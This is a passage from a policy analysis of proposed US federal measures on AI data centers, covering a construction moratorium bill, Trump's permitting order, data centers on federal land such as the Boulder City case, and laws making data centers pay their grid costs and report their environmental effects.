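The bill contains no penalty for breaking the halt. The energy secretary could make future permits depend on compliance, but state and local offices issue most of the permits that data centers need. The federal government would probably have to ask a court to order each violator to stop. Data center construction sites are large and hard to hide, which would make enforcement easier.

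Owners of half-built data centers would probably sue for compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property. They might lose, because in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But a halt with no end date, imposed on projects already under construction, would give the owners a stronger claim.

Three examples show how the definition and the halt would work together.

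**A 15 MW site built for AI** is too small for the hardware test, but the AI-use test has no minimum size. At New Carlisle's efficiency, 15 MW would run about 9,000 H100s, enough to serve a popular chatbot to a great many people, and a court would probably call that "at scale." The developer of a new site could also argue that the AI-use test covers only facilities that "are used" for AI, and an unfinished building isn't being used yet. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would exempt small AI sites from a halt on new construction until they opened. The test would be better if it covered sites that a company intends to use for AI.

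A 50 MW cloud site with air cooling and 10-kilowatt racks would not meet the hardware test. It exceeds 20 MW, but it has neither powerful racks nor liquid cooling of its hardware. Chillers that cool the air would not change this, because their liquid never reaches the computers. Construction could go ahead as long as the site did not train or run AI models at scale. However, if the owner designed even one rack to receive 20 kilowatts, the hardware test, read literally, would cover the whole site.

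**New chips at an existing AI campus.** The halt applies to upgrades at existing sites, and the bill defines a data center to include its equipment and server racks. Replacing old chips with faster ones would almost certainly count as upgrading. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks more like repair, but the bill does not specify where repair ends and upgrading begins. The sponsors' summary is misleading because it describes a halt on "all new AI data center projects" and does not mention existing sites.

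The ban on upgrades closes the gap left by a limit stated only in megawatts. But it would also stop operators from making improvements that neighbors want, such as quieter fans or cooling systems that use less water, if a court considered the work an upgrade. An exemption for changes that reduce pollution, noise or water use would solve this without adding computing power.

### Ordinary cloud services

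The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a moratorium would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. It said data centers also support banking, air travel and remote medical care.

The bill would do less damage to these services than the coalition suggests. Existing data centers would stay open, and companies could keep building conventional ones like the 50 MW site in the example. The bill would affect construction workers much sooner, because their jobs depend on projects that would stop immediately.

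The objection is stronger for cloud companies that run AI and ordinary services on the same campus. The bill treats the campus as one data center, so a company that ran AI models at scale in one building could not expand the building next door, even if that building held only email servers and bank records. A halt of a few months would probably cause little trouble, since companies plan for spare capacity, but after several years customers could face shortages and higher prices. Congress could reduce the harm by applying the halt to individual buildings, or by defining "at scale" as a number of AI chips.

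### The conditions for lifting the halt

The halt would continue until one or more new laws ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth among the public;
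- every AI data center that a company builds or upgrades afterward meets five conditions:
  - it does not raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills;
  - it does not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
  - the communities it affects have the power to approve or reject it;
  - it receives no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation;
  - it creates union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements.

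One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Without this requirement, a developer could argue in court that several laws together had met the conditions and ended the halt.

Lacalle calls the result an open-ended ban, because Congress would have to agree on everything from labor policy to the meaning of safe AI. Some of the conditions are impossible to meet if read strictly, because any large building does some harm to the environment and no policy can guarantee that AI won't displace anyone.

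Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing its laws. The conditions are better understood as the sponsors' demands in a future negotiation.

Politically, repeal would be much harder. It would need a majority in the House, normally 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators could keep the halt in place long after most of Congress wanted to end it. A fixed end date, like the one-year limit New York set for its pause, would remove that danger. But companies could then wait for the date to pass, and supporters would lose most of the pressure they want the halt to create. As a compromise, the halt could expire after a year or two unless Congress votes to renew it.

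### Reports and inspections

The bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a report on AI data centers every three months and publish it on the Energy Department's website. For each data center, including those already operating, the report would give energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals and noise. It would also describe each center's financing, jobs and wages, and any agreements over land or with utilities and governments.

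To check this information, the secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. Mandatory checks would be much stronger than a voluntary disclosure program. They would also help residents who have struggled to learn what a developer promised local officials and how far a site's water use exceeds the estimates in its permit applications.

Each entry would also have to include a certification that the data center had used no federal, state or local subsidies. An existing data center that had received a state tax break could not truthfully provide one, and the bill has no provision for that case.

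The list omits the number of chips at a site, their computing power and the models that companies train there, which is surprising for a bill that cites the danger of human extinction. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report much of that information. Inspectors might learn some of it while deciding whether a site runs AI "at scale," but the quarterly reports would mostly help people worried about utility bills, water and air. Congress could fix this by adding a few lines to the list.

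### Supporters and prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate bill without cosponsors. Ocasio-Cortez had nine when she introduced the House version on June 24, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). By early November she had 20, all Democrats, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary. Including Ocasio-Cortez, that is 21 of the 218 members needed for a majority of the full House. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

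The most powerful supporter of a moratorium is Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who is in line to become its chair. He endorsed the idea on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A month later he softened his position, saying in an interview that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and keep a moratorium as an option if that failed (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

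The House Democrats who gathered outside the Capitol on November 17 called for the moratorium itself. They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to lead the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, also spoke, as did members-elect Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, according to the Times Republican.

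Some progressives want to stop AI development as well as construction. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill in September that would pause work on every AI system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new federal department issued safety rules. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Heffernan counted 12 cosponsors for the bill in early November.

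Democratic leaders have not endorsed a moratorium. On June 30, Jeffries said it was not a position he had taken "at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). In July, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, told union leaders that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had never opposed building them. On November 18, Food & Water Watch called on Schumer to step down over his support for a bill to speed up permits (Gladstone, 2026, *Schumer Must Step Down After Pushing Pro-Data Center Permitting Bill*). Senate Democrats reelected him leader on December 1, according to Lau and colleagues.

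Other Democrats on Pallone's committee are preparing milder bills. Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a single large bill covering electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Kathy Castor of Florida said she understood Pallone's reasons but did not think Congress could stop everything at once.

In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it would end once Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. That guarantee is one small part of what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez demand. A halt limited to electricity costs might attract more Republicans, but it would end without any new rules on AI itself.

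Even with all 56 Democratic votes in the new Senate, the moratorium's supporters would need four Republicans to end debate. They would then face a veto from Trump, which Democrats could not override without more Republican votes. The Democratic leadership is also unconvinced, so the bill has almost no chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then it is more useful as a threat, but Pallone's threat will have little effect on companies that expect the president to veto any halt.

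## Build faster and limit state and local obstruction

According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026), companies expect a veto because Trump wants more data centers, which he sees as a source of economic growth and part of a competition with China. Since July 2025, his administration has shortened federal reviews, asked Congress to override many state AI laws and opened federal land to developers. Much of the industry supports this program, and some Democrats share its aims.

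### The competition with China

Fetterman responded to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill by saying "A moratorium is China First," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Chips age quickly, so the United States has to keep building to hold its large lead in computing power. A very large site takes about two years to build, so delaying a permit in 2026 leaves the country with less computing power in 2028. If advanced AI brings a large military or commercial advantage, even a short delay could be harmful. Supporters of faster construction would rather see American companies develop it first, because those companies are subject to American law.

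Some critics of the administration accept part of this argument. Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat who has fought a data center in her state, said the United States still needs to compete with China and may need some data centers to do so. People disagree about how much a pause would help China catch up.

Competition with China is a reason to build quickly, but it does not justify overriding local votes. A better argument for doing so is that AI's benefits are spread across the country while the noise and strain on water fall on the neighbors, so every town may refuse a data center that would do the country more good than harm. Towns often do this with power lines and airports. Polling gives this argument only modest support. In the ABC News poll, opposition to data centers in people's own communities was only six points higher than opposition to building more anywhere in the country.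 If most opponents just wanted them built somewhere else, the gap would be much wider.

### Jobs and tax revenue

In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition said that American data centers had supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Counts of jobs "supported" usually include employees of suppliers and of businesses where workers spend their wages. Both totals cover existing data centers of every kind, which a halt would leave open, so they indicate the industry's size but not how many jobs or how much tax revenue a halt would prevent.

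The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated in October 2026 that a single data center project supports 5,200 jobs and adds $680 million to its state's economy during two years of construction. Most of those jobs end when construction does, as TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land* points out. For a proposed complex on Alaska's North Slope, state officials expect up to 1,500 construction workers at the peak but only 50 to 150 permanent staff, according to KNBA's *Alaska approves 50-year land lease for large natural gas-powered data center* (2026).

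Tax revenue is a stronger argument, because it continues after construction ends. According to Saxena, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has 233 data centers, projects $1.3 billion in local tax revenue from them in fiscal 2027. That is about $5.6 million per data center.

States also give up some tax revenue to attract developers. Texas exempts qualifying equipment from its 6.25 percent sales tax if the developer invests at least $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs. On $200 million of equipment, the exemption would be worth $12.5 million, or $625,000 for each required job.

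The revenue has not made data centers popular in Loudoun either. A county supervisor proposed a moratorium in July 2026, and a consultant who helps developers win local approval told Saxena that residents despise the facilities. Some developers now offer households tens of thousands of dollars in return for approval, and Trump has suggested paying residents a "dividend," according to TechRadar. Such payments would at least go to the people who live with the noise, while county tax revenue may not.

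### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Developers also complain that they cannot predict what each place will require. Lance Alvarez of NTT Global Data Centers said at an industry conference in November 2026 that developers often reach a town without knowing what local officials will want. At the same conference, Giulia McHenry of AT&T argued for federal permitting rules that override conflicting state requirements. Under such rules, developers would know in advance which documents to file and when to expect a decision, and residents would know when they could comment.

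Congress could secure those benefits by standardizing forms and deadlines while leaving states and towns free to reject a project. Taking away that freedom would need a separate justification, such as the national interest in computing power. At the same conference, an adviser at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency described a milder approach, in which each state could adopt or ignore guidance. He suggested that states ease reporting requirements for developers that invest in the surrounding community, but did not say which ones.

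### The July 2025 permitting order

Trump's main instrument so far is Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. It also covers what such facilities depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, chips and networking equipment. It names gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" power sources, a category that excludes ordinary wind and solar farms.

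A project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any AI data center large enough to fit the definition also passes the second test, so the other three tests matter mostly for power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. A 50 MW data center falls outside the order, even though the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill could stop its construction.

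Qualifying projects can benefit in several ways:

- **Environmental review.** Agencies had ten days to list their existing "categorical exclusions," which are types of action that normally do little environmental harm and so need no detailed study. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality is to help them create new ones.
- **Federal money.** If federal aid, such as loans or grants from the Commerce Department's support program, covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies will presume that the aid does not trigger an environmental review.
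- **Timetables.** A federal permitting council can post a project's review schedule on a public website and move eligible projects into an existing fast-track program.
- **Pollution rules.** The EPA is to change regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws to speed up permits, and to identify contaminated land that developers could reuse.
- **Wildlife.** For sites that the Interior and Energy departments identify, agencies are to hold one broad consultation on endangered species covering ten years of common construction work.
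- **Wetlands.** The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers need their own nationwide permit, which would approve a whole class of work in advance.
- **Land.** The Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases.

The order binds only federal agencies, so a county can still refuse to rezone a field and a state commission can still set the terms of electricity service. For a privately financed site on private land, the EPA changes probably matter most, because state agencies apply federal pollution rules when they issue air and water permits.

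A later president could revoke Trump's order in a day, just as it revoked Biden's January 2025 order on data center leases. New EPA regulations would last longer because replacing them requires another round of rulemaking.

### State AI laws and local siting in the March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a three-page framework for AI legislation. In its press release, it warned that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). This warning was about state laws on AI itself, and the framework treats decisions about where to put data centers differently.

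The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) describes three things that states could no longer do: regulate the development of AI, penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. One likely target is a California law that requires large AI companies to publish and follow plans for managing risk.

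The White House says Congress should not override zoning laws or other powers that "determine the placement of AI infrastructure." A county could still reject a data center, but its state could not regulate how a company develops AI models there. People who fear AI itself would have fewer state laws to rely on, so more of them may fight data center construction.

Kraus warns that the exception may be narrow. A state rule on a data center's water use or noise does not determine where the building goes, and the administration might argue that such a rule regulates AI development. That argument would be weak against a noise limit but much more plausible against a state law that capped the number of AI chips at a site.

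The framework also recommends that Congress speed up federal permits, especially for power plants built beside data centers, and keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. It recommends against creating any new federal body to write AI rules, which would exclude a licensing agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023. None of this has legal force unless Congress enacts it, and starting in January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor.

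### Data centers on federal land

The administration can use federal land to get around local opposition without a new law. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West, and the federal government owns about 80 percent of Nevada. BLM records show proposals for at least 17 data center campuses and 13 related projects on more than 24,000 acres in six western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. One developer wants about 9,000 acres in Utah for a campus powered by small nuclear reactors. Many of these applications may never lead to construction.

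The Energy Department has separately chosen four of its own properties for possible data centers: the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Idaho National Laboratory and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It announced them in July 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands*. All four have long been used for nuclear work, so heavy industry would be less of a change there than on open desert. Titus said that military bases or the Nevada nuclear test site would suit data centers better than land next to towns.

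### Boulder City, Nevada

The first approval on BLM land was for a site beside Boulder City, a small city near Las Vegas. In 2023 the BLM had allowed Townsite Solar 2, a subsidiary of a Texas hedge fund, to build a solar farm with batteries on 80 acres there. In 2025 the company asked the BLM for permission to build a data center on that land instead. It also applied to build one on a neighboring city-owned parcel.

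In May 2026 Boulder City's planning commission recommended rejecting the project on city land after more than three hours of public opposition. On June 26 the BLM approved the data center on the federal parcel. The company then withdrew its application to the city (Solis 2026, *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land*).

The BLM approved the data center without studying its environmental effects. It used a "determination of NEPA adequacy," a checklist for concluding that an earlier study already covers a new proposal. The earlier study was for a 19 MW solar plant, but the data center would draw up to 167 MW, according to KTNV's *How feds swapped a solar farm for a data center*. The BLM's announcement, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026), cited Trump's permitting order in support.

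Boulder City had estimated that a data center on its own land would bring in about $2.3 million a year in rent, taxes and fees. The company's last publicly disclosed rent payment to the BLM, for the planned solar farm in 2023, was $1,207.67, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*. The city still expected to provide police and fire services. The data center would use three times as much power as the whole city and connect to the same substation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026). The city council voted unanimously in July to appeal, and environmental groups filed their own appeal.

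On September 1 the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges within the Interior Department, halted the project while it considered the case. According to the law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), the judges thought the opponents would probably win because a data center differs from a solar farm in its design, energy use and environmental effects. They also criticized the BLM for saying that both projects would take "12 to 18 months" to build, which hid a 50 percent increase in construction time, from 12 months for the solar project to 18 for the data center. They considered the national interest in AI infrastructure, but applied the same standard they use for pipelines.

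Later that month the BLM asked the board to set the approval aside so it could review the application again. Boulder City objected that the motion did not commit the BLM to a new environmental assessment or to public involvement, and that granting it would end the halt, according to KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center* (2026). In mid-October the board set the approval aside and affirmed that the BLM must conduct a separate environmental review, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026).

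The BLM can still approve the data center after a proper study, since the board objected to the missing study and not to the data center. KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight* reports that an unnamed employee called the new review "lip service" and predicted approval, though that is one person's opinion. The company says it will bring in its own power, use no drinking water for cooling and cover the full cost of serving the site.

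The shortcut seems to have delayed the developer. If the BLM had begun a full assessment when it received the application in 2025, it might have finished by now. Beatty Wozniak, which advises energy companies, tells developers to allow 12 to 24 months for appeals and to involve local governments early. It also notes that the Interior Department changed its review procedures in February 2026, partly in developers' favor. The next approval may therefore be harder to overturn.

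### Bills to keep data centers off federal land

Opponents say the administration is using federal land to get around local votes. American Journal News reports that Trump and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promote the use of federal land partly for that reason. The Boulder City case supports this charge against the government more than against the company. The company had applied for both parcels before the planning commission voted, so it did not turn to the BLM only after losing. But the BLM approved the project a month after the vote without consulting the city.

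In the Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said responsible developers would ensure they did not harm important federal lands. Lauren Bogard of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, questioned why developers need public land at all. She argued that data centers can be built elsewhere, unlike mines and oil wells, which must go where the minerals are.

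Several Democrats have proposed bans. Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced the No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act in July 2026. House Republicans blocked it, and she plans to revive it. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced the Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act on November 11. Titus's narrower bill would require a new environmental review before the BLM could amend an existing permit to allow a data center, which would prevent a repeat of the Boulder City shortcut. In November, 115 groups asked the administration to pause data centers on public land while the public debates whether they belong there.

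Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee from January, is working on her own bill. Trump could veto any of these measures. Democrats might do better to add a clause to the Interior Department's annual funding bill that forbids the BLM to spend money on approving data centers. Trump would find that bill harder to veto, but Congress would have to renew the clause every year. Neither approach would affect private land, where developers have built nearly all of their data centers.

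## Allow data centers that pay their costs and report their effects

Many members of both parties would let companies keep building data centers on private or public land if the companies paid for the power plants and grid equipment the centers need. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act made part of this position federal law. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November 2026, as The Post Millennial's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act signed by Trump* (2026) reported. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. A separate bill that would require large AI data centers to report their environmental effects every year is still in committee.

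### The case for making companies pay

A utility that builds a substation or power line usually recovers the money from its customers over several decades, through rates that regulators approve. If regulators treat a data center's new substation as part of the general system, households pay for some of it. Kathy Castor, the Florida Democrat who co-sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, called this unfair in her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) because the data centers belong to some of the richest companies in the world. Her Republican co-sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, said the country must build to compete with China but should not make families subsidize the growth (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026).

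Charging companies the full cost of new power lines also encourages them to build where the grid has spare capacity. A company that pays only part of the cost has little reason to avoid places where a line would be expensive.

Developers have a reason to accept the charge. Fear of higher bills has contributed to local opposition and proposed moratoriums, and Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) argues that towns and regulators may approve projects more readily if they can see that data centers pay their own costs.

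### What a grid upgrade costs a household

Suppose a utility's existing network costs $200 million a year to run and pay off, and its customers use 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Customers then pay $10 per megawatt-hour for the network. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, close to the American average, pays $100 toward the network, plus the cost of the power itself.

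A data center that draws about 570 MW around the clock now joins the grid. It adds 5 million megawatt-hours of demand a year and needs $600 million of new lines and substations. The $600 million is realistic, since Mondaq's *From Rejection To National Rulemaking* reports that connecting to the grid can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If repayment, profit and upkeep come to 10 percent of the price each year, the upgrade adds $60 million in annual costs.

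| Who pays | Data center, per year | Household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center arrives | none | $100 |
| All customers share the upgrade according to use | $52 million | $104 |
| The data center pays for the upgrade only | $60 million | $100 |
| The data center pays for the upgrade and a share of the old network | $100 million | $80 |

Sharing the cost of the upgrade adds only $4 a year to the household's bill, because the data center also helps pay for the old network. If the upgrade cost less than $500 million, the household's bill would fall even if it shared the cost. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory probably detected this effect in states with spare capacity. A $1 billion upgrade would raise the household's payment to $120.

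The household would lose most if the data center closed early, because the remaining customers would have to cover the whole $260 million. The household would then pay $130 a year, partly for equipment nobody needed. Cost rules therefore usually require a developer to provide a financial guarantee before the utility starts building.

### The companies' pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026, according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits them to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay those rates whether or not they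 use the power, which would protect the household in the example if the data center closed. The other two promises are to hire and train local workers and to make backup generators available to the grid during shortages when possible.

No one can enforce the pledge. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power* notes that it has no penalties and gives customers no right to sue. The article predicts that consumer advocates will cite the pledge in state rate cases as evidence of what the industry accepts. The pledge also does not cover developers that did not sign, although the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, joined in July.

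### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Broadband Breakfast reported that Evans said his bill, H.R. 9340, would write Trump's pledge into law. It would do so only weakly, because it would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which lists policies that state regulators must consider but may reject.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) applies the standard to new contracts for data centers with a peak demand of 100 MW or more at one site or campus. Their rates would have to recover the full incremental cost of any generation, transmission or local distribution upgrade they need, even if they later stopped buying power. Incremental cost is the extra spending needed to serve the data center, which is $60 million a year in the example. Developers would also have to provide money or guarantees before the utility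 began work.

State regulators would have one year to start considering this standard and two years to decide. A regulator could hold a hearing and then reject the standard as unsuitable for the state. The bill would also exempt states that had already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one, or put one to a vote in the legislature. Read literally, the last exemption would apply even if the legislature had rejected the comparable standard.

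The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026, though some Democrats who supported it wanted it to go further. Jennifer McClellan of Virginia called it a good first step but said she would prefer to require data centers to pay, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

On September 30 the bill failed in the Senate, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Only four Democrats voted for it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Schumer dismissed the bill as "totally optional." The election was five weeks away, and Jon Husted of Ohio, the Republican leading the effort, was in a difficult race in which data centers had become a liability for him.

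Democrats instead offered the GRID Savings Act, a bill by Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. It would require large data centers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. It would also give FERC authority over how customers of 150 MW or more connect to the grid, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*.

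### The cost rules in the Affordability and Jobs Act

Heinrich also wrote the Affordability and Jobs Act with three other senators, and they released its text on the day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed. The signed act requires data centers to pay for new generation and transmission, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Legal 500 reports that the September text has one rule for transmission charges and another for a utility's whole cost of serving a data center.

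The transmission rule covers data centers of any size that connect to the high-voltage grid. Under a 1994 FERC policy, a utility generally charges a customer either a share of the existing network's cost or the cost of new equipment, whichever is higher. The September text makes data centers pay both, as in the last row of the table, and uses the extra money to lower other customers' charges. Data centers that let the utility interrupt their service when the grid is short of capacity would get a lower rate.

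FERC has 270 days to revise its policy, another 270 to propose a binding rule and a year after that to finish it. Counted from the signing, these deadlines allow a final rule as late as May 2029, four months after Trump leaves office. Consumer advocates from five states said an earlier FERC order, in June 2026, had not addressed how to divide upgrade costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

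The second rule is a "ratepayer protection floor" for data centers that connect after enactment and need 20 MW or more. A utility may not pass any of the incremental cost of serving them to other customers. That cost includes new power plants, storage, transmission and local wires. A developer cannot avoid the floor by dividing a project among sites, because sites under common ownership count together.

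States may set stricter terms. They can charge data centers more than the incremental cost and give the surplus to other customers, or require data centers to build or buy enough new generation to meet their own demand. A state can also hold a competition for grid connections and choose the projects that offer other customers the most.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the act could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than current policy would. Household bills could still rise. In regions such as PJM, utilities buy much of their power in a shared market, where strong demand raises the price for everyone. A rule about the cost of serving one data center may not capture that increase, because no single data center causes it.

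### Faster permits in the same law

Supporters of the cost rules had to accept faster construction in return. The act changes environmental reviews under three major laws, limits who can sue over a project and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The White House expects the changes to help companies build more data centers. Critics object to the act's limits on revoking permits that an earlier administration granted.

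Most Democrats in Congress voted against the act. Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania said it would constrain the courts and gut environmental standards, while Ritchie Torres of New York supported it because clean energy needs new transmission lines, according to Townhall's *Trump Signs Major Anti-Red Tape Legislation Into Law* (2026). Other opponents wanted to wait until January, when Democrats could negotiate with majorities in both houses.

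The best environmental argument for the act is that it could lead developers to build fewer gas plants. A transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit and a gas pipeline less than three, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). Developers who cannot get grid power have proposed about 90 GW of their own gas plants, more than four times the total power of the data centers in Epoch AI's dataset. Evergreen Action, a climate group, expects faster transmission permits to bring developers back to the grid. This will take years, however, and meanwhile the cost rules give developers another reason to stay off the grid, since a data center with no grid connection needs no grid upgrade.

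### Annual environmental reports

Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Nanette Barragán of California, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) on June 8, 2026. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the Senate version (S. 4727) the next day. The bill would require any AI data center with a rated capacity or peak load above 50 MW to report annually to the EPA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Connected sites would count as one data center. A 2024 bill would have made reporting voluntary.

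The reports would cover energy and water use and air and water pollution, and the EPA would publish everything except confidential business information. An operator might claim that this exception covers its electricity use, because a data center's power reveals roughly how much computing it can do. The bill would be stronger if it listed figures that companies could never withhold, starting with total energy and water use.

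The penalty is also weak. If an operator did not report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the problem. If the report was still missing six months after it was due, the agency could impose a fine based on the data center's size and the length of the delay. The bill sets no dollar amount, so an administration that favored building data centers could make the fine trivial. The bill also provides no money for the extra work.

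Barragán argues that residents cannot comment usefully on a project without clear information. One of her examples is an AI data center in Memphis that ran dozens of gas turbines for months without air permits (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). Annual reports would probably have come too late to prevent that, but they would have given neighbors an official record of the pollution.

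She also described businesses in Vernon, near Los Angeles, that wonder whether a data center has raised their electricity bills. Environmental reports would not show whether one has, because bills depend on how regulators divide the costs. And one data center under construction there has 49.5 MW of secured power, just below the reporting threshold.

### How much cost rules slow construction

Cost rules will probably slow the largest companies very little. The $600 million upgrade in the example is 6 percent of the $10 billion that Saxena reports Amazon's cloud business is investing in two Mississippi data centers. The difference between the cheapest and most expensive arrangements in the table is $48 million a year, or about half a percent of that investment. Even if the extra $35 billion in transmission payments all came due in one year, they would equal only about 5 percent of the AI capital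 spending that Lacalle expects in 2026.

The disputed costs in a real case were similar. When Amazon wanted more power directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, opponents told FERC that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. FERC rejected the arrangement in November 2024.

Delay matters more to these companies than the price of a substation. Waits to join the grid exceed five years in many cases, according to Mondaq, and each month can cost a developer millions in lost revenue. A company would gladly pay for an upgrade that let it open a year earlier. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the technology industry welcomed the Affordability and Jobs Act, and the value of opening sooner helps explain why.

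Smaller developers are more at risk because some reserve grid capacity before they have a customer and may be unable to guarantee hundreds of millions of dollars in advance. If they drop out, the largest companies could get connected to the grid sooner.

Some powers left to states could slow construction more than any charge. If a state required every data center to bring its own new power plant, none could open until its plant was built. A state could also limit growth directly by granting few grid connections.

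### What people who fear advanced AI would gain

The cost rules do almost nothing to address worries about AI itself, because they apply equally to a data center that trains a dangerous model and one that stores photographs. The charges depend on electricity use, so they also encourage operators to use more efficient chips, as a cap in megawatts would.

The rules may even weaken the campaign for a halt. Hawley's proposed moratorium would end with a guarantee on electricity rates, and Congress has now passed something close to one. If bills stay flat, voters may still object to noise or to AI, but advocates of a halt would lose the complaint about rising bills that won them many of their allies.

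The reporting bill would give the government a yearly record of large AI data centers and their energy use, which inspectors might one day use to check compliance with an international agreement. For that, the record would also have to list the number and type of chips at each site, information that isn't needed for an environmental report.

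## Leave the decision to states and communities

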